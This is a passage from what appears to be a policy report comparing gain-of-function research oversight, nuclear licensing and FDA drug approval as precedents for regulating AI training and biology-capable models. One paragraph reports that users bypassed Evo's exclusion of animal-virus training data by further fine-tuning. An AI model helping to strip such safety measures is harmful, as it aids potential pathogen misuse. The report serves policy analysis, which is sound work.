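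NIH had trouble with an earlier rule of this kind. In 2016 its staff questioned a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. Emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* indicate that an NIH committee decided the funding pause did not cover the plan. NIH let it go ahead on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Five years later NIH told Congress that some mice had become sicker with an altered virus than with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had submitted the data in 2018. NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. The dispute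 shows that a rule about surprises depends heavily on the researchers, who have to notice the result, decide that it counts and report it against their own interests.

### How often the trigger fired

HHS reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office that ran the reviews. Two of the four had passed scientific review in 2013 and were then held up by the 2014 pause, so the framework identified at most two new projects.

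The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had counted three proposals referred to HHS for review by January 2023, all of them from NIH. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised HHS for being unclear about how it reviewed and approved proposals, and found gaps that could let risky research through. GAO was particularly worried about the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which it concluded "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and left HHS with no assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO also repeated a 2009 recommendation that someone in government should assess the risk from privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

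The NSABB reached similar conclusions the same month. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports that the board thought the framework focused too much on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. The board also thought the framework could miss work on a virus that spread only moderately well, and it wanted to remove some exclusions for disease surveillance and vaccine development.

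A total of four is hard to interpret. Such experiments may be rare, scientists may have avoided proposing them because they expected opposition, or agencies may have screened proposals poorly. To find out which, someone would have to review the proposals that agencies did not refer. GAO did not identify any project that agencies should have referred to HHS and didn't.

The 2025 grant review produced far larger numbers. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended NIH awards, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis. A letter from NIH deputy director Matthew Memoli listed another 172 that NIH might suspend.

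These figures measure something different from the four reviews. HHS looked at projects only after a funding agency had decided they met the definition, whereas in 2025 NIH wanted every project that might conceivably meet it. NIAID staff drew up a list and then removed the projects they thought were not dangerous. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The larger total therefore includes work that NIAID specialists had already judged to be outside the definition.

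### Too loose or too strict

Critics of the 2017 framework complained that its vague wording let dangerous work escape oversight, while microbiologists now complain that vague wording stops harmless work. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) protested that the suspensions had affected research that was essential to public health and already under close review, and it repeated the objection a year later. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's Allen Segal, who would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

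Wain-Hobson thinks objections like these confuse ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind. In *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), he challenges defenders to name one case in which the dangerous kind helped develop a test, drug or vaccine. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who wants to repeat the H5N1 experiments, but it does not help much in judging tuberculosis research, where scientists may only be looking for resistance that patients' bacteria will develop anyway.

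Both complaints are partly about incentives. An agency using the 2017 framework had usually decided it liked a project before it considered referring it. Referral meant delay and perhaps refusal, and little happened to officials who failed to refer a project. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who overlooks dangerous work can lose five years of funding, while one who reports too much loses only time. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Similar wording could therefore produce too few referrals under the old policy and too many under the new one.

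The complaint about harmless work currently has better evidence, because anyone can count the suspended grants. NIH has also held back flagged projects for more than a year without a working procedure to clear them. But the policy's test of serious consequences for society could release many of these projects once reviewers apply it. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply. More precise criteria should help with both complaints, although a scientist who knew exactly where the line was could design an experiment to stay just short of it.

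### Forecasting what a training run will produce

Reviewing experiments by what they might produce is the closest precedent for restricting AI training. When a developer begins a large training run, nobody can test the new model because it does not exist yet. The developer has to estimate its abilities from earlier and smaller models, much as a virologist estimates what an altered virus will do from related viruses. A drug regulator has an easier task because the drug already exists when the company applies to sell it.

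GAO's objection would probably apply to a law that covered training runs "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous model. The developer would know the most about the likely result and have the most to lose by predicting a dangerous one. Auditing predictions that a model would not be dangerous would help, as would requiring the developer to stop and report if the model proved more dangerous than predicted.

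A virologist usually sets out to change a particular trait, so a reviewer can learn a lot from the purpose of the experiment. AI developers mostly train for general ability, and a model that gets better at biology and programming may become more useful to someone building a weapon even though nobody intended that. A trigger that depended on the developer's purpose would miss this. However, a developer can pause a run and test the partly trained model, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a virus spreads between people, which is why Fouchier and Kawaoka used ferrets. Tests of AI models have their own problems, but the developer can at least repeat them during training.

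The 2026 biology policy covers proposals to make organisms designed on a computer, but it exempts purely computational work, including developing models that could design new pathogens, unless a country or organisation "of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

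### From dangerous experiments to tests for AI

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues had already argued against relying on controls at the point where someone makes the organism. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, but people in places without screening can use a model's design once it is public. The group, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities before release.

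They proposed to take those abilities from the seven results in the dual-use policy. For each result, they asked what an AI model would have to do to help someone reach it. In simplified form, some of their pairs are:

| Result of concern in the laboratory | Ability to look for in a model |
|---|---|
| The agent does more harm | Designing a pathogen that causes worse disease |
| It gets past immunity or a vaccine | Designing a virus that existing immunity does not stop |
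| It spreads more easily | Designing or predicting how well a pathogen spreads |
| An extinct agent exists again | Guiding someone through the work of recreating it |

Developers would design tests for each ability to suit the type of model. A chatbot might answer a bank of questions, while a model trained on genetic sequences would need computational tasks. The developer would decide in advance what score was too high and how it would respond, such as by restricting access or removing dangerous knowledge from the model. The group looked at 12 developers in March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such thresholds.

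Pannu and colleagues rejected lists of pathogens for this purpose, though they would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms. A developer whose model failed to help with anthrax might wrongly conclude that the model was safe, even if it could help design something new. They also thought it was too narrow to test whether a model helps plan an attack. Two small studies of models from mid-2023 had tested this and found no statistically significant advantage over an internet search. Neither study included models trained on biological data, or chatbots that can operate such models for the user.

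The group wanted developers to focus on testing whether their models could help cause a pandemic in people, or something comparable in animals, plants or the environment. It did not want them to test for every possible misuse, which would be impossible and would hold back useful science. The 2026 policy later took a similar approach by combining its seven results with serious consequences for society.

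Biologists have worked with these categories for two decades, so AI developers would not have to invent their own. But the categories describe kinds of harm without specifying how much help from a model is too much. Pannu and colleagues admit that this is difficult to quantify, and instead ask whether a model "meaningfully" increases the number of people who could do great damage. That is about as vague as "non-trivial likelihood", but it should be easier to make precise, because testers can give the same tasks to people with and without the model and compare the results. Because these tests are run on a finished model, they do not require a forecast, but they also cannot be used to decide whether a training run should begin.

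Users can also change a model after its release. The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data because they were worried about misuse. But anyone could download Evo, and in less than two months other scientists had bypassed this precaution by training it further on viruses of that kind, though the ones they used were harmless viruses employed in gene therapy. For a model that people can download, the tests would have to cover what users could add to it later.

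## Nuclear licensing by quantity of material and proof of design

Radioactive material is easier to classify than a pathogen or an AI model. A gram of plutonium-239 is equally radioactive whoever holds it, and nobody can give it new abilities, as other scientists did with Evo. American nuclear regulation uses two triggers. For the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, the trigger is the amount of radioactive material a facility holds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial nuclear power, requires a licence for every power reactor, regardless of size.

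### Adding up the material

DOE sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, a scheme some researchers want to copy for AI. An accident at a Category 1 facility could do significant harm outside the site. In Category 2 the significant harm would be limited to the site, and in Category 3 to the area close to the accident. Category 1 is mainly for large reactors, so the amount of material matters mostly for the other two.

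The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) gives thresholds for hundreds of radioactive substances. DOE calculated each one from a dose of radiation. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that, in a standard accident, would give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that would give someone just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, including medical scans.

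Most facilities hold a mixture, so DOE divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results. A total of 1 or more puts the facility in the category. A laboratory might hold these amounts, measured in curies, a unit of radioactivity:

| Substance | Amount held | Category 3 threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 24.8 curies | 61.9 curies | 0.4 |
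| Cobalt-60 | 203 curies | 290 curies | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

Neither substance alone would put the laboratory in Category 3, but together they do. The Category 2 thresholds are far higher, at 20,800 curies for caesium-137 and 258,000 for cobalt-60, and the laboratory's fractions of those thresholds add up to about 0.002.

The contractor that runs a facility in any of the three categories must write a safety analysis for DOE to approve. Facilities below Category 3 don't need one, so contractors have a reason to stay below it. Some material does not count towards the total, including sealed sources that have passed impact and heat tests, and ordinary products such as smoke detectors. Contractors can also count buildings separately if an accident in one could not spread to another. But if a facility's stock varies, the contractor must count the largest amount it will hold. A facility with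 enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a chain reaction goes into Category 2 unless the contractor can show that a chain reaction is impossible.

A contractor can also argue that less of its material would get into the air than DOE assumed. The standard threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies, because DOE assumes that half of it would escape in an accident. If the phosphorus is in a solid or a solution, perhaps only 1% would escape, and the threshold could rise to 600 curies. But the contractor may not count filters, alarms or other safeguards, so the category still depends on the hazard and not on how well people control it.

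Experts disagree about where to set the thresholds even when the physics is well understood. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) found that DOE allowed contractors to choose among three sets of thresholds. One set allowed a Category 3 facility to hold 781,000 curies of cobalt-60, three times the amount in DOE's 2018 standard, because it used a less cautious assumption about how the lungs absorb the material. The board, an independent federal body, warned that some facilities might be in too low a category and lack the right safeguards. It also criticised the 2018 standard for ignoring doses to particular organs, which matters for plutonium because it collects in bone.

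The categories have survived the current drive to cut regulation. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) puts expiry dates on some of the department's rules, but not on the one that requires the categories. The department explained that this rule supports the Price-Anderson system of accident compensation and that an expiry date might deter market participants.

Compute thresholds for AI are also based on a quantity, but nobody can convert FLOP into expected harm the way DOE converts curies into a dose.

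### Permission to build and permission to run

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whether a company needs a licence depends on the kind of facility, so it cannot avoid the requirement by building a small reactor or pointing to a good safety record. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power, issued the licences until Congress transferred the job to the new NRC in 1975.

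The older route, which is still available, has two steps:

1. **Construction permit.** The company submits a preliminary safety analysis of the site, the main features of the design and the worst accidents. The regulator's staff review it and prepare an environmental assessment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives its opinion, and there is a public hearing.
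2. **Operating licence.** As construction nears its end, the company submits a final safety analysis of the plant it has actually built, along with operating limits and emergency plans. Neighbours can ask for another hearing.

This let companies start building before they finished the design, and let regulators learn from the first plants while reviewing the next. But a company could also spend billions on a plant that never ran. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s, but the state and county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and it never went into commercial operation.

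In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. A company submits an essentially complete design, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. Companies can also get a site or a standard design approved in advance.

The first project to use this route was the expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its owners applied in 2008 and got the licence in 2012, and the two new reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Settling everything at the start works only if the design is complete, and Vogtle's was not. The builders kept finding details they had to change, and many of those changes needed a licence amendment.

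### Proving that a design is safe

In the 1950s the AEC had no record of accidents to learn from. Its staff therefore imagined the worst accident they thought credible, which engineers call a design-basis accident, and asked the designer to show that the plant could survive it without harming the public.

For a water-cooled reactor, the hardest case is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it will melt if the water drains away. The analyst must also assume that outside electricity fails and that the most important pump, valve or generator does not work. The calculation must show that emergency pumps keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C and that people at the site boundary receive no more than a set radiation dose. The analyst repeats the exercise for a dozen or more other accidents, such as a surge in power,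 and sets operating limits that keep the plant within the analysis's assumptions.

The AEC relied on several safeguards, following a principle called defence in depth. A reactor has multiple barriers, so that the failure of one does not release radiation. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them all. Distance from towns and evacuation plans protect people if every barrier fails.

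British regulators demanded proof in another way. Britain began licensing reactors after a fire at Windscale in 1957 spread radioactive material across the countryside. Operators came to justify each plant with a safety case, a structured argument that the plant was safe enough for its intended use. They had to explain why their own plant was safe, while an American applicant could mostly show that it had followed detailed rules. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil platforms after Piper Alpha exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Some AI companies now write safety cases for their models.

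Safety cases suit new designs because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for each one first. But an operator that already believes its plant is safe may collect only arguments that support that conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

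*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) raises a related objection to companies that want language models to draft their licensing documents. Engineers learn why the plant is safe and weigh alternative designs by writing these documents, so automating the writing could remove much of its benefit.

### From the worst accident to the likelihood of every accident

A list of design-basis accidents leaves out anything experts consider too unlikely, and in the early years experts had little basis for judging likelihood. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that a severe accident with no containment could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the figure to 45,000, and the AEC did not release it. In 1971 the AEC estimated that a reactor would suffer major core damage only once in 100 million reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

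Probabilistic risk assessment was supposed to replace such guesses. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the engineer Chauncey Starr laid the groundwork in 1969, and the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) introduced the method in 1975. Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and list the systems that ought to respond. They estimate how often each system fails, multiply the figures along each path to an accident, and add up the results. An assessment can stop at core damage, continue to the release of radiation from the containment building, or extend to illness and death among the public.

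One path, with invented but plausible figures, looks like this:

| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| Outside electricity fails | 0.03 times a year |
| First emergency generator fails | 0.05 |
| Second emergency generator fails | 0.05 |
| Nobody restores power before the fuel overheats | 0.1 |
| Core damage by this path | 0.0000075 times a year |

The result is about one core-damage accident per 130,000 reactor-years. If the containment building failed in one out of ten of these accidents, a large release would happen by this path about once in 1.3 million reactor-years.

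The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose both are in the same basement, so that whatever stops the first has a 50% chance of stopping the second. The second 0.05 becomes 0.5, and the frequency rises tenfold, to one accident in about 13,000 reactor-years. Much of the later argument about nuclear risk has been about failures that share a cause in this way.

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. About two Americans in 1,000 die of cancer each year, so the cancer goal allows roughly two extra deaths a year per million people.

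These goals are hard to apply directly, because they depend on the weather, the local population and how quickly people leave. NRC staff usually use two simpler benchmarks:

- Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- A large release before neighbours can evacuate should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

The path in the table would use 7.5% of the core-damage benchmark if the generators failed independently, and 75% if they shared the basement. The goals and benchmarks guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence.

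### What the accidents showed

WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, and other critics attacked the figures. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC found the method sound but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Guerra and Khlaaf write that the study had weak data on equipment reliability and overlooked causes of accidents such as earthquakes and ageing parts. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

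Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments made the reactor appear to have too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

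The design-basis approach had focused on huge pipe breaks, and much less on small leaks made worse by confused operators. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large breaks did, so the accident made risk assessment look more useful, even though it also cast doubt on the numbers. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

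The failures at Fukushima in 2011 had a shared cause. An earthquake cut off outside electricity and set off a tsunami, more than twice as high as the plant was designed for, that flooded the site. Only one emergency generator kept running. Three reactors melted down, and explosions and radiation from each made it harder to save the others. Analysts had usually studied one reactor at a time and concentrated on failures inside the plant. The operator could have acted sooner, since it had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres.

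With Chernobyl in 1986, these are the three accidents that have destroyed cores at large commercial plants. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total:

| | Core damage | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, counting reactors | 5 | About 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| World, counting accidents | 3 | About 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| United States | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

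These rates are all worse than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but there have been too few accidents to prove that reactors fail to meet it. At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and three or more about a third of the time. At the WASH-1400 rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. That study covered two American designs, so a comparison that includes Chernobyl, a very different Soviet design, is a little unfair. The AEC's 1971 estimate was plainly wrong, because it implied about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing even one accident by now.

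The count leaves out smaller and earlier reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966, and adding them would raise the rate. But operators have made many improvements since 1979, and no American power reactor has melted since then. That record is consistent with the benchmark, but confirming a much lower rate would take tens of thousands more reactor-years. Regulators therefore have to judge most claims about very rare accidents by the quality of the analysis.

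Risk assessments have probably been more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often accidents happen. An engineer who learns that both generators are in the same basement can move one without knowing whether the true accident frequency is one in 13,000 or one in 50,000. Guerra and Khlaaf, who are otherwise critical of WASH-1400, credit it with drawing designers' attention to unlikely accident sequences that the list of design-basis accidents had missed.

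### How much the rules cost

As reactor orders grew between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff's caseload rose by about 600% while the staff grew by about half. The average time to process a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months. Regulators also kept finding problems after construction had begun. By 1976 they had ordered 64 changes at one reactor.

Critics of the regulators blame these changes for much of the collapse in orders that followed. Tearing out finished work is expensive, and every month of delay added interest at the high rates of the 1970s. They also object on safety grounds, because utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

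The industry also made its own mistakes. Utilities ordered ever larger reactors before they had experience with the previous size, and customised nearly every plant. MIT researchers who broke down American construction costs found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. They also found that the cost of containment buildings had more than doubled by 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this increase. But strict quality rules can require more supervision, so regulation may have caused some of the indirect expenses too.

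Regulation probably caused a large part of the industry's trouble in the 1970s, mainly by changing the requirements during construction, but Vogtle suggests that licensing time is no longer the main problem for large plants. Its licence took about four years, but the first new reactor took another eleven to enter service. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and the contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Faster licensing alone would not have made Vogtle cheap. For a small company with a new design, the cost of applying is a bigger obstacle. NuScale spent about $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor before it had a plant to sell power from.

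### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

President Trump took the industry's side of this argument. On 23 May 2025 he ordered the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months, as NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported. Joe Dominguez, whose company Constellation runs more American reactors than any other, said at the signing that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones". The order also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the NRC had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them.

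By mid-November the NRC had issued four important rules:

| Rule | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Adds an optional licensing route for any type of reactor | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Test data | Applicants can reuse results from DOE and military demonstration reactors | Final on 22 October 2026 |
| Hearings | Most contested hearings must finish within 18, 12 or 6 months | Applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
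| Advisory committee | Outside experts review fewer matters | Due on 1 February 2027, unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |

The NRC began preparing Part 53 before the order. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) traces it partly to a nuclear innovation law that Congress passed several years earlier. The older rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so the designer of a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt has to request many exemptions. Under Part 53, the designer proposes its own measures of risk and shows that the plant meets them. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

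Probabilistic risk assessment therefore becomes much more important. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell 2026) explains that it mostly supplements the older rules, but that under Part 53 it determines which equipment matters for safety and how much emergency planning and security a plant needs. The NRC expects applicants to include outside hazards and the effects of reactor units on one another, both of which analysts had neglected before Fukushima. But a new type of reactor has little operating history from which to estimate failure rates, and a similar lack of data was one of the weaknesses of WASH-1400.

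Part 53 also drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the principle that operators should reduce radiation doses below the legal limit where the cost is reasonable. In response to objections, the NRC said its general radiation rules were enough, though Trump's order told it to reconsider the principle in those rules too. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is abandoning established protections without a tested replacement, partly to supply electricity to AI companies, and that the NRC is losing its independence.

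The rule on test data depends on what DOE is doing. Trump also opened the way for DOE and the military to authorise reactors without a direct role for the NRC. DOE then rewrote its internal safety orders for a pilot programme. It did not have to seek public comment, which the law requires only for regulations, as an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) explains. DOE shared the new orders with the ten companies in the programme, and the public learned of them only when NPR obtained copies. In February 2026, Michigan Public reported that DOE had published the orders after a freedom of information request. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the rewrite "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities".

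A company can now apply for a commercial licence using results from a reactor that DOE authorised under these orders. The Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the change, while the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York opposed it, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents fear that classified data will be hard to check and that DOE accepts different levels of risk. The NRC answered that it would still review each application independently. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* adds that applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one.

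This is a reasonable safeguard if the NRC has enough experienced people to apply it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

The changes to hearings look less drastic. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) notes that hearings used to take years, partly because they didn't start until the staff had finished their technical review. Hearings will now start soon after the NRC accepts an objection. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped a plan to make opponents argue their whole case before it had decided whether to hear them. But with earlier hearings, opponents may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions.

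The advisory committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and will no longer routinely review licence renewals, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, but the committee's reviews will also exclude emergency preparedness outside the plant, and it will lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Three Mile Island and Fukushima came as surprises, so the NRC may regret losing outsiders who can raise problems nobody asked them about.

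### Why reactor licensing is enforceable

Supporters and critics of the overhaul argue about how much proof a company should provide and who should check it. They mostly take for granted that the government can find every reactor and stop an unlicensed one. Four features of nuclear power have made that possible.

Nuclear material is scarce. Most reactors need enriched uranium, which only a few plants in the world produce. Inspectors can weigh and count the material and detect its radiation. A company that wanted to run a secret reactor would first have to get fuel from a supplier that the government already watches.

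Nuclear sites are large and fixed in place. A conventional plant takes years to build and needs cooling water and power lines, so nobody can hide one. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at almost every operating plant. It can also order changes to a reactor it licensed decades ago if it discovers a new danger.

Reactor physics is well understood. Scientists can calculate how much heat and radiation a given core produces, and engineers can test pumps and valves until they fail. But early regulators knew less than they thought. AEC research between 1958 and 1964 indicated that a melting core could burn through its steel vessel and the containment floor, and later tests on a small model suggested that emergency cooling water might flow straight out of a broken pipe. The AEC had already licensed reactors by then. The licensing system lasted despite these discoveries because the existing plants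 could still be modified, though at great expense.

Finally, only about two dozen companies run the roughly 95 American power reactors, and each has billions of dollars to lose if the NRC shuts a plant down. A meltdown at any plant would also turn the public against all of them. Nine months after Three Mile Island, the companies set up their own institute to inspect plants and share reports of near misses, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach every operator.

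Very small reactors could weaken some of these advantages. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build microreactors at military bases, and several developers hope to make such reactors in factories and deliver them by truck. If there were a thousand small sites, the NRC could not station two inspectors at each.

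## Drug approval and the ban on untested products

Every power reactor contains enough radioactive material to hurt people, so the government does not have to prove that a new one is hazardous before requiring a licence. Many new drugs are fairly harmless, but American law restricts all of them. The U.S. Code (2020) bans the sale of a new drug across state lines until the company has an approved application, which must include full reports of tests on whether the drug is safe and effective. The ban applies because the drug is new, so officials do not need evidence of danger to keep it off the market.

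A drug is legally new if experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for the use on its label. Even an old medicine can count as new if a company wants to sell it for another disease. Whether something is a drug at all depends largely on what the seller claims. Peppermint oil is a food when sold as a flavouring and a drug when sold as a treatment for stomach cramps. This makes the trigger easy to apply, because a company that wants to sell a medicine has to tell people what it is for. It also leaves a gap, because makers of dietary supplements can avoid the approval process by not claiming to treat any disease.

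### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug on cells and animals to find the toxic dose, the organs it damages first and a dose low enough to try on people. It then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, which contains these results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* bars investigators from giving the drug to human subjects until the application takes effect. The application then exempts the drug from the ban on unapproved products, so the company can lawfully ship it to the doctors running the trial.

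Three phases of trials follow. The typical numbers of people here come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*:

| Stage | People | Main question | If the FDA does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigational application | None | Is the first trial reasonably safe? | The trial can start after 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the drug, and what are the side effects as the dose rises? | Testing continues |
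| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work in patients? | Testing continues |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Testing continues |
| Marketing application | None | Is the evidence good enough? | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Does it cause rare or delayed harm? | Sales continue |

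The last column shows the default rule, which applies if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. American drug law uses opposite defaults at different stages. If the FDA does nothing, a company can give the drug to a few dozen closely monitored volunteers but cannot sell it to millions of people. Legislators drafting the current bills for reviewing AI models also have to choose a default.

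In a typical Phase 3 trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know which. The company chooses the main measure of success in advance, such as deaths within a year, and usually discusses it with the FDA. Choosing in advance keeps the company from measuring 20 things and reporting only the one that happened to improve.

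Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. FDA reviewers reanalyse the company's data, inspectors may visit the factory, and outside experts sometimes give advice. The review usually takes less than a year, whereas the trials take several. After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects, and the FDA can demand more studies, put a boxed warning (the strongest kind) on the label, or take the drug off the market.

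### How two disasters built the system

In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, the company's laboratory checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 shipments went out. The American Medical Association ran the first toxicity test, after patients had died. FDA inspectors recovered most of the medicine, but the rest killed 107 people by the FDA's count, or 105 according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), a medical history of the disaster. Many of the dead were children.

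The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with false labels, and Massengill's label listed the ingredients correctly. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the FDA could extend, so a slow or understaffed agency would let drugs through.

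Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness, nearly reached the American market. An American company, Merrell, applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. It was still pending when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. Thousands of affected babies were born in Europe and 17 in the United States, where the FDA had never approved the drug. The American cases occurred partly because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and the law then required hardly any supervision of such trials.

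The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments closed both gaps. The FDA had to give positive approval before a drug could go on sale, and it gained control over trials on people. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. The definition, quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials.

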